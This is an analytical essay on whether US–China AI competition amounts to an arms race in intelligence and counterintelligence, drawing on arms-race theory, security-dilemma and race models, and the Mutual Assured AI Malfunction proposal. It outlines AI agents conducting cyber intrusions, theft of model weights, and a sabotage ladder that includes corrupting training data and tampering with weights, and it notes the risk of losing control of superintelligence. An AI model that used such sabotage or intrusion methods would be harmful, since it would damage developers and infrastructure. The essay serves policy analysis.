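# Is great-power competition over AI an arms race in intelligence and counterintelligence?

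## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Great-power competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is the contest among the strongest states, chiefly the United States and China, to build and use AI and to limit what rivals gain from it. Part of that contest is between intelligence services. Intelligence here means collecting and analysing information about others, often in secret, to inform a state's decisions. Counterintelligence means finding, blocking and deceiving other states' spies. Many officials and commentators call the result an arms race. Some security scholars think that description is wrong, and some think it does harm.

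### The claim as its supporters put it

Supporters of the claim point out that much of what states want to know about each other is stored on computer networks, in quantities that no staff of analysts could read. AI can search software for the flaws that let an intruder in, and it can translate and sort what the intruder takes. A defender can use the same systems to find the flaws first and to notice odd behaviour on a network. They conclude that a state has to lead in AI, because with weaker AI it would lose more of its own secrets and learn fewer of its rival's.

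Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), predicted in an April 2026 speech that the "battle of cybersecurity will be a battle of artificial intelligence" and that whoever best harnesses AI models will wield "enormous power". *Spy vs. AI* in Foreign Affairs treats an AI race as already under way and urges the United States to be first to benefit from AI and first to protect itself against it. The Financial Times commentary *China's own Mythos is coming* argues that allied cyber security "depends on maximising the US lead over China in AI". Joshua Thibert, a former Defense Department counterintelligence agent, writes of a "technological arms race" in Global Security Review's *Redefining Espionage* (2026) and equates technological leadership with global power.

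Chinese officials use similar language. In the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry (MLex, 2026, *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry*). In a September 2026 article, he called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China or mention China's own offensive operations.

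These statements are evidence of what officials believe, or want others to believe. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis, regards most declarations of an arms race as political rhetoric, often used to press for more spending. The argument also assumes that the leader in AI will win because AI matters for stealing and keeping secrets, which does not follow. A lead gives little advantage if a defender with a slightly older model can close most of the security holes that a newer model would find.

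### Spying with AI, spying on AI, and defending against both

Jim Baker (2018), a former general counsel of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), distinguished several issues that talk of a race tends to lump together. In *Artificial Intelligence – A Counterintelligence Perspective*, he expected states to use AI against each other and also to steal or corrupt each other's AI. He therefore thought the United States had to protect its own AI from foreign spies and protect itself from foreign uses of AI.

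Spying with AI includes cyber espionage, which means breaking into computer systems to take information rather than damage them. It also includes sifting material that an intelligence service has collected by other means, and helping officers who recruit human sources. Much of the recent concern is about AI agents, which are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text and computer code) connected to software tools so that they can carry out many steps of a task by themselves. An agent could probe a network, read the error message and try another route without a person typing the commands.

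Spying on AI can have many targets. Baker's list includes fast processors, software, data, money and the small number of people with the right skills. A present-day list would also include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. The most tempting targets are frontier models, the most capable ones in existence at a given time. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a borderline case. A rival can collect those outputs by questioning the stronger model as an ordinary customer would, and so acquire some of its abilities without copying its weights.

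Counterintelligence is the defence against both. The executive order that governs US intelligence, as Baker quotes it, includes efforts to identify, deceive, exploit and disrupt foreign espionage and sabotage as well as to protect against them. Counterintelligence officers recruit sources inside hostile services and turn the other side's spies into double agents, so much of this defence looks like spying to the rival.

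Baker adds that, for a spy, the best operation is one the victim never notices. Public evidence about espionage is therefore skewed towards operations that failed or that somebody chose to disclose.

A handful of services do most of this work for the United States and China:

- The CIA gathers intelligence abroad, mainly by recruiting and running human sources.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect sensitive US government networks.
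- The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States, much as the Security Service, or MI5, does in Britain.
- China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) oversees both intelligence and the secret police, and so combines work that the United States divides between agencies.
- The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has its own intelligence and cyber forces.

### Wallace's definition of an arms race

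In ordinary speech, "arms race" can mean almost any rivalry, but political scientists have needed a stricter definition. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) asked whether arms races make serious disputes between major powers more likely to end in war, so he had to decide which military build-ups counted as arms races.

An arms race is abnormally fast growth in the arms or military spending of two or more rivals, driven by their rivalry. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021), director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that Wallace required "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more nations. Their capabilities had to be roughly comparable, and their foreign and defence policies had to depend heavily on each other. The growth had to come from the competition between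 them, "not from domestic forces exogenous to this rivalry". Samuel Huntington likewise wrote, in an essay reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1987), that the military preparations of two states in an arms race are directly interrelated.

Wallace quantified "abnormal". Military budgets historically grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. A budget that grows by 4.5 per cent a year doubles in about 16 years, compared with just over seven years at 10 per cent and about three at 25 per cent.

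Wallace scored each pair of states by smoothing each one's spending over time, calculating its rate of increase before the dispute, and multiplying the two rates. Multiplying keeps one-sided build-ups from scoring high. A pair scores 100 if both states' spending grows at 10 per cent, but only 20 if one state's grows at 20 per cent and the other's at 1 per cent.

Wallace found that 23 of 28 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 disputes that did not follow one. Later researchers who measured arms races differently found a much weaker link, and in one case no link they could distinguish from chance. Claims that there is an arms race and that countries are sliding towards war therefore need separate evidence.

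### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2019 that the term "AI arms race" is inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) introduced her article by saying that AI is many technologies and that most of their uses are probably not military. Scharre agrees with Roff. He thinks AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, and that a country that adopts it widely may gain more from higher productivity than from any military use.

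Scharre then examines each of Wallace's conditions. He grants that the United States and China arguably have comparable capabilities and interdependent policies. But he thinks the claim fails on spending, because AI made up less than 1 per cent of the US defence budget in the year he examined. Private investment is far larger, but he thinks counting it would weaken the case for the word "arms", because most of it has nothing to do with weapons. In a later interview that Rodriguez summarises, Scharre calls the contest an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the organisation that manages to absorb the technology.

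Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, doubt that anyone can say what "winning" in AI would mean for a country. Lewis points out that battleships and missiles could be counted, whereas AI statistics are so varied that a careful selection can support any story. Baker's essay contains one possible definition of winning. He thought that a country that built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at roughly human level across the full range of tasks, might gain a permanent advantage, though he acknowledged that many scholars doubted it was possible.

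CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) starts from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, but still expects many AI arms races instead of a single one. The premise is a strong objection to the idea of one race for AI as a whole. It is a weaker objection to a narrower claim about spying, because a system built to break into a rival's networks is much closer to a weapon than a chatbot is. Even then the distinction is unclear, since the same model may find software flaws for both attackers and software companies. Any fair test has to examine the purpose of particular efforts.

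The label can also affect how states behave. Scharre worries that states that believe they are racing will skimp on testing and field unsafe systems. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and a co-author warn of "suboptimal arming", a build-up that poorly matches the threats a state faces. They find precedents in the nuclear competition, where fears of a rival's lead sometimes proved exaggerated.

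### The security dilemma

Scharre prefers an older and looser idea, the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming law-abiding people. States have fewer such options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

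Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, their advantages would cancel out and both would have spent the money for nothing. The memorandum recommended building the railway and, Jervis notes, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build one.

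Charles Glaser points out in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that making a rival less secure is not always bad for the state that does it, and may even deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival reacts in a way that leaves the first state no safer than before, or less safe. Jervis thought the dilemma was milder when defending is easier than attacking. The cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of stopping it is usually called the offence–defence balance.

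Some uses of AI in spying are purely defensive, while others could serve either defense or attack. Repairing one's own software threatens no one. But a service that uses AI to look for flaws in widely used programs can repair or exploit them, and a rival cannot easily tell which it intends to do. This can happen without fast-growing budgets, so two states can be in a security dilemma without being in an arms race.

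### Predators, prey and spy-catchers

Biologists use "arms race" in yet another sense. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, describe how an adaptation in one line of animals, say predators, favours a counter-adaptation in another, say their prey, which in turn favours a further change in the predators. If this continues, the result may be what they call a runaway escalation. "Escalation" here refers to the adaptations, whereas in international politics it means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, for example from spying to sabotage or from sabotage to force.

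Spies and spy-catchers fit this picture better than they fit Wallace's. Their contest is asymmetric because one side hides and the other searches, whereas two navies build much the same ships. Progress can also be uneven. Dawkins and Krebs discuss birds that are very good at detecting a cuckoo's egg in the nest but very bad at detecting the chick that hatches from it. A security team that catches most intruders as they try to get in, but few of those already inside, would be in a similar position.

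Constant change may also bring no lasting advantage. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) reviews the hypothesis that species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, while their average fitness stays the same. Baker describes counterintelligence in a similar way, though without drawing on biology, as each side watching the other without end. Dawkins and Krebs allow that a race may end, either because one side drives the other to extinction or because both reach a point where neither gains by changing, but some races may continue in cycles.

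The analogy is limited because states, unlike foxes and rabbits, can negotiate. They can also decide that a particular secret is not worth the effort.

### Five tests

The strict definition and the looser ideas suggest five tests for the claim that great-power competition over AI is an arms race in intelligence and counterintelligence that tends to escalate. The first three tests come from Wallace, and the other two are additions.

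1. The rivals are roughly comparable, and each one's policy depends on the other's. Scharre's concession about the United States and China concerned their power in general. For spying, the comparison has to be between their intelligence services and their AI.

2. Effort on both sides grows abnormally fast. Wallace's benchmarks apply, 4 to 5 per cent a year as normal and 10 to 25 per cent as a race, but "effort" is broader than his military spending. Governments keep much of their intelligence spending secret, so staff, computing power and the number of operations may have to stand in for money. Size matters too: a team that goes from ten people to twenty has grown by 100 per cent and may have changed nothing.

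3. The rival causes the growth, and commerce or domestic politics does not. This is probably the hardest test to apply, because, as Lewis stresses, dozens of private companies are developing AI for profit. The thing to ask is whether the effort would have grown anyway had the rival stood still. Timing helps, and so does design: a measure that answers a specific move by the other side is better evidence than a speech that mentions China or the United States.

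4. The gains largely cancel out. Scharre describes states in classic arms races as spending ever more with little or no net gain over each other, and the Red Queen hypothesis has the same shape. If one state pulls steadily ahead, or if AI lets defenders everywhere shut intruders out, the competition is of some other kind.

5. There is a plausible path to escalation. Wallace treated war as a possible effect of arms races and kept it out of his definition. A path has to consist of steps that governments might really take. One candidate begins when a state discovers an intruder in its power grid and cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare sabotage. Much then depends on attribution, which means working out who was behind an intrusion, and with what confidence. A government that answers quickly may answer the wrong country, or treat espionage as the first move of an attack.

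The full claim requires all five conditions. A competition that meets the first three is an arms race in Wallace's sense, even if it never makes war more likely, and one that meets only the fourth, while budgets stay steady, is an arms race in the biologists' sense.

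## Theory on when spying drives a race and when it restrains one

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English mathematician, meteorologist and pacifist, devised the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. He assumed that each state arms in response to the other, while the cost of arms holds it back. Two equations express the idea:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure restraint, since a state that already has many arms finds it harder to pay for more. The constants g and h stand for whatever makes a state arm regardless of its rival's level, such as an old grievance. Goodwill can make them negative.

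The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), with a matching expression for y. If ab is greater than kl, restraint outweighs reaction and the levels settle at that point, wherever they began. If ab is smaller than kl, and g and h are positive, both levels grow without limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that the two states are identical, with a = 0.5 and g = 1, that both start at zero, and that time is measured in years. With k = 0.4, each level climbs towards 10, reaching 6.3 after ten years and 8.6 after twenty. With k = 0.6, each reaches 17 after ten years, 64 after twenty and 191 after thirty, and keeps growing without limit. The growth rate approaches 10 per cent a year, which happens to be Wallace's threshold for an arms race.

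In Richardson's model, each state knows what arms the other has, whereas real states rely on estimates. If k is 0.4 but each state overestimates the other's arms by half, each behaves as if k were 0.6, and a race that would have levelled off escalates without limit. Accurate spying would stop that escalation. But if the states had been underestimating each other, accurate spying would push both to arm more.

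### Measuring effort in a contest between spies

For intelligence services, x and y stand for effort rather than missiles, and every measure of effort, from staff numbers to computing power, is imperfect. Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, imagines an observer who can see everything two rival services have collected. Even that observer would struggle to tell which was ahead, because a service may not understand what it has stolen, and political leaders may ignore what it tells them.

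Because spying is secret, a state can react only to the operations it discovers. Suppose k is 0.8 but each side catches half of the other's operations. The effective coefficient is then 0.4, and the contest settles. If both sides learn to catch three-quarters, the coefficient rises to 0.6 and the contest keeps escalating. Better counterintelligence could therefore speed up a race if governments respond to a discovery by spying more, but may slow it if they respond by repairing their networks.

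The constants g and h matter for the third test, whether the rival causes the growth. If commercial AI gives both services better tools every year, g and h rise, and both states' efforts rise together even if k and l are zero. A simultaneous rise is therefore weak evidence that either state is reacting to the other.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

Richardson assumed that states react to each other. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan 2017) explains why they might react to espionage in particular, even when neither wishes the other harm.

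He begins with the long preparation that a serious cyberattack needs. A state can build a missile at home and aim it later, but to disable a particular power station through its computers, attackers usually have to get into the network well beforehand, study it, and sometimes refine their code on a replica. The resulting code is hard to use against any other target. A state that only wants the option of attacking in a future war therefore has a reason to break in during peacetime.

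Defenders also have reasons to break into networks. Buchanan describes a case from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The NSA's network defenders asked the agency's hacking unit to help them learn more about a group of Chinese hackers. The unit got into machines through which the group routed its operations, and then into five computers from which it launched them. There it found the group's source code, its new tools and information about future targets, who included White House officials and employees of defence contractors. In another case, the defenders foresaw a Chinese attempt to hack four senior American military leaders and blocked it.

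The victim of such an intrusion, however, cannot tell what it is for. Buchanan points out that the hackers who wiped the computers of Sony and the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intruder would. The victim's guess is likely to depend on how much it trusts the intruder, how vital the network is and how threatening it finds intrusions in general. It may decide that the rival is only keeping its options open, or it may conclude that an attack is coming and try to strike first.

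This is a security dilemma in Jervis's sense, made harder because one of the best defensive measures is itself an intrusion. Governments routinely enter rivals' computer networks to watch for attacks, which is comparable to invading a rival's territory to station troops who watch for an invasion.

In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of reviews of Buchanan's book, the political scientist Jon Lindsay accepts most of the argument but doubts that escalation follows. He argues that spying and sabotage rely on the same hidden access, so a failed attempt at sabotage also exposes a source of information. A state that values the information will usually leave the network running. Lindsay adds that discovering an intrusion may make a government back down, if it learns that it would lose a war. He also notes that the American U-2 spy plane that strayed into Soviet airspace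 during the Cuban missile crisis could have started a war but did not.

Another reviewer, Rebecca Slayton, sees more reason for concern because hidden access does not last. The longer intruders wait, the more likely the victim is to find them, and a routine system change may accidentally shut them out. In a crisis, Lindsay's patient spy might therefore have to choose between using the access and losing it. Nina Kollars raises a complication that could have the opposite effect. Skilled hackers move in and out of government service, and a victim may hesitate to retaliate against a state if it is unsure whether that state sent them.

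### Cyber conflict as an intelligence contest

Rovner, who spent a year as a scholar at the NSA and US Cyber Command, shares Lindsay's view that most cyber conflict is an intelligence contest. He lists five elements of such a contest: collecting information about rivals; exploiting it; undermining rivals' morale, institutions and alliances; sabotaging their capabilities; and putting assets in place to gather intelligence in case of war.

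Rovner's essay in the *Policy Roundtable* by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues contrasts an intelligence contest with an open arms race. In an arms race, states display weapons to convince a rival that it cannot keep up, whereas an intelligence service succeeds by keeping its rival ignorant. An intelligence contest also has no obvious end, because threats will not persuade a competent service to stop collecting information and no quantity of stolen documents amounts to victory. Rovner thinks states can, however, deter attacks on critical infrastructure, because such attacks take a lot of time and money and would invite a ferocious response.

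An intelligence contest can have limits even if it never ends. During the Cold War, American and Soviet services came to expect aggressive methods from each other but left officers' families alone. Rovner says that services can reach such tacit understandings over a long competition, and that their leaders keep to them because a breach would do more diplomatic harm than the information is worth. He also suggests that spying can ease tension, since states that know more about each other may feel able to keep fewer troops abroad, and covert action may substitute for open war. But he concedes that aggressive espionage can also prolong hostility when both sides have reasons to improve relations.

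In Richardson's equations, such a contest has g and h well above zero and ab less than kl. The services spy whatever the rival does, but costs and tacit rules keep the level of spying from growing without limit.

Michael Warner, a historian at the NSA and Cyber Command, doubts that the restraints still hold. In his contribution to the roundtable by Chesney and colleagues, he argues that secrecy used to keep intelligence work small, because secret operations are slow and lose their value when exposed. Computer networks let states do things that resemble covert action on a far larger scale, and he thinks the larger scale has made this a different kind of activity. The roundtable's contributors split almost evenly over whether cyber conflict is an intelligence contest.

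Warner wrote before AI agents could run intrusions, but his objection applies more strongly to them. An agent that does most of an operator's work makes each operation cheaper, which lowers a. In the example above, with k still at 0.4, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.35 is enough to turn a contest that settles into one that keeps escalating. Chesney and Smeets suspect that operations lose secrecy as they gain scale, which would partly offset this effect. The Cold War services also had decades to work out tacit rules, and it is hard to see how the United States and China could already have an understanding about, for example, corrupting a rival's AI while it trains.

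Both camps expect activity in cyberspace to grow. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, they agree that states have incentives to do more there and that most of this activity is not war. They disagree about what the growth will lead to.

### Two models of a race to build AI

Other theorists have modelled races to build AI itself, and asked whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score is certain to win.

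The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on ability and the less a team can get ahead by skimping on safety.

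Armstrong and colleagues then find the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. They do this for three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
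|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is the safest case throughout, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. Their results on espionage are more mixed. A spy moves the teams from the fourth column to the fifth, which never reduces the risk when enmity is at its maximum but reduces it from 56 to 42 per cent when enmity is 0.5 and capability is less important.

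The pattern depends on which teams cut corners. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. As µ rises, it remains fairly common for the runner-up to be close, but it becomes rare for every team to be weak.

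Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up but limit it to two states and drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their model a state's chance of winning is

Pr(1 wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, capability minus safety. The parameter m is called decisiveness. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning. The chance rises to 65 per cent if m is 6 and to over 99 per cent if m is 50. If m is infinite, the state with the higher score always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

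More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model, because a small sacrifice of safety increases the chance of victory by more. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether it is good for rivals to know about each other. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and safer when m was below that. When luck matters more, two evenly matched states have less reason to cut corners, and they quickly become more careful if they can see that they are evenly matched. A state that knows only that it is weak keeps cutting corners for longer.

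The earlier result is therefore a special case that applies near the end of a race, when everyone knows what remains to be done and the faster team wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues think openness is safer early on, when nobody is sure which route will work.

### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the competition in intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the Americans would believe they were far behind and give way. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

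Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest, credible disclosure by Moscow might have prevented the race. That is plausible for the years before 1961, but their own figures cast doubt on it as a general lesson. The United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it knew it was ahead. Good intelligence had removed one reason for building missiles, but the government kept building them for other reasons.

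Both models take what the rivals know as given and don't model espionage, which Emery-Xu and colleagues leave to later work. Spying can show a state where its rival stands, and the models capture the effect of that knowledge. But spying can also help the state catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Soviet spies sped up Moscow's atomic bomb by a year or two.

The second effect looks worse in these models. Armstrong and colleagues find that when everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a theft that cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 also halves the safety level from 0.6 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 per cent. This would not happen if spies learned only how far the rival had progressed and stole none of its secrets.

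### Spying as verification

Satellites provide the strongest historical case for spying as a restraint. In 1961, photographs from orbit did much to correct the American estimate of Soviet missiles. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check on each other using "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and not to interfere with those means. Each government in effect accepted the other's espionage, because neither would have signed without a way to catch cheating.

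*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps an enemy attack. A satellite that counted missile silos could meet both requirements. Rovner adds that good counterintelligence may make a state more willing to accept arms control, because it is less afraid of what an inspector might learn.

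AI is harder than missiles to inspect from above and, as Lewis noted, harder to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments with the same evidence might reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Each might also enter a confrontation believing it would win, unaware that the other had already broken into its networks.

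Large data centres are visible, and Katzke and Futerman think a project to build the most powerful AI would need so much construction and electricity that a rival would notice it. But a photograph of the building cannot show what the computers inside are doing, and they acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less computing power. AI that breaks into networks can run on the same machines as any other software, so satellite photographs would not reveal it.

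### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a more forceful use of spying. They argue that a state would feel threatened if it saw a rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival might lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project. Since every state would expect this, none would dare to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

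They set out the threat as a ladder:

1. Spies gather information about the project from developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Saboteurs secretly damage it, for example by corrupting training data, tampering with weights or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre or the power plants that supply it.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

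Hendrycks and colleagues think the lower rungs would usually be enough. They expect that a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would let a state spy on most AI companies. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage could pass for bad luck. Burying a data centre to protect it from missiles would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

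To keep the stand-off stable, they recommend that states make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a harmless commercial service by mistake. They suggest that an AI system might inspect a site and report only whether it complies, which would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified. They do not intend the stand-off to last for decades.

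The nuclear analogy is weakest on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, but a state following this strategy has to act before a rival's AI becomes decisive, so it has to know how close that AI is. This makes the measurement problems that Rendall and colleagues describe dangerous. A state that overestimates its rival, as the US Air Force did in the 1950s, might attack a project that posed no threat, and one that underestimates its rival might wait too long.

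Secrecy also makes it difficult to deter a rival by threatening sabotage. Lawfare's *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* argues that cyberspace is good for intelligence but bad for deterrence. A threat to sabotage a project is most convincing if the saboteur can prove it has access, but the proof shows the defender what to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a rival need only believe that some access exists, and that the evident weakness of companies' security may be enough to convince it. The rival would have to keep believing this even after the companies made serious efforts to improve their security.

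The strategy also relies on the overlap between spying and sabotage that Buchanan feared. A spy on the first rung has much of the access that a saboteur on the second needs, and the project's owner cannot tell which one it has found. Hendrycks and colleagues want clear rungs so that nobody misreads an intrusion, but they also value covert sabotage because it leaves few signs. Governments that hide their actions cannot easily signal how far they mean to go.

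### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any state could win such a race. They wrote after a US congressional commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. People who favour a race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, racing is a mistake.

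Part of the argument is that if rivals can spy on the American project, they can steal its results and keep pace, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. If they cannot, they will see the United States approaching a decisive advantage they are unable to match, and may attack to prevent it. Successful counterintelligence would therefore protect the project's secrets but make an attack on the project more likely.

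Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack a US project to build superintelligence, and reject each. Rivals might not realise what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but that requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. They add that a race makes humans more likely to lose control of the AI, and that even a controlled superintelligence could give the few people who ran it enough power to end democracy at home.

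They conclude that the choice between racing and restraint is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will also hold back. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a mutual race is worth 1 to each, racing alone is worth 2, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine, so even quite poor verification could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

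However, this result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a state expects racing alone to be worth 12, it will race whatever it believes about its rival, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that war, loss of control and the threat to democracy keep this payoff low. A leader who thinks those dangers are small, or who trusts his own engineers, will estimate it higher, and spying on the rival will not change his mind.

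Where the trust dilemma applies, intelligence about the rival can determine whether a state races. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. If its spies could show that the chance of China building it was really 5 per cent, it would hold back. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

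Katzke and Futerman hope for an agreement only on superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and both will be widespread. Most of the AI that intelligence services now use falls into this general category.

### What the theories predict

The theories imply different responses when a state discovers a rival's spying. If reaction outweighs restraint, as in Richardson's runaway case, the state would expand its own operations, and the rival would expand in turn. If Rovner is right, the state will protest, repair the damage and carry on spying much as before, unless the intruder was in something like a power grid. Buchanan would expect the worst misreadings when the network is vital and relations are already bad. The formal race models imply that AI developers would take weaker precautions after learning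 that a rival has almost caught up, especially if a small lead seems likely to decide the outcome.

Theory doesn't provide values for k or a, and nobody has measured them for intelligence services. AI could move them in either direction, by making intrusions easier or by helping defenders fix the vulnerabilities that intruders exploit. Nobody can yet say how decisive a small lead in AI is, although both the danger of a race and the value of spying on one depend on it.

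## Historical and economic evidence on whether leadership in AI decides national power

The claim that the leader in AI will win is a chain of three predictions. First, the leading country will get better models before its rivals do. Second, those models will bring it better intelligence, better weapons and faster economic growth. Third, this advantage will compound, so that the leader will be too far ahead to catch by the time rivals have equally good models. History is most useful for judging the second prediction, and recent measurements of AI are most useful for judging the first and third.

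### Who makes the argument

Both parties in Washington claim that leadership in AI decides national power. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would "fall behind everywhere". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes both statements and disagrees with them.

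In her Foreign Affairs essay *Spy vs. AI*, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argues that AI calls for an intelligence effort like the one that produced the U-2 spy plane. In the early 1950s, she recalls, the United States relied mainly on German reconnaissance photographs from the Second World War because its own surveillance could no longer get into Soviet airspace. It built the U-2, which was producing vital intelligence within a few years. Neuberger thinks private companies give the United States its advantage in AI.

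*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), asks whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and leaves the question open. A small lead in computing power could be decisive if the benefits of AI come in jumps, but would matter little if they rise gradually. One of the paper's examples is planning. Some plans look good for several moves and fail only at a later one, so a state whose AI can plan that far ahead can set traps that a rival with a shorter planning horizon cannot avoid.

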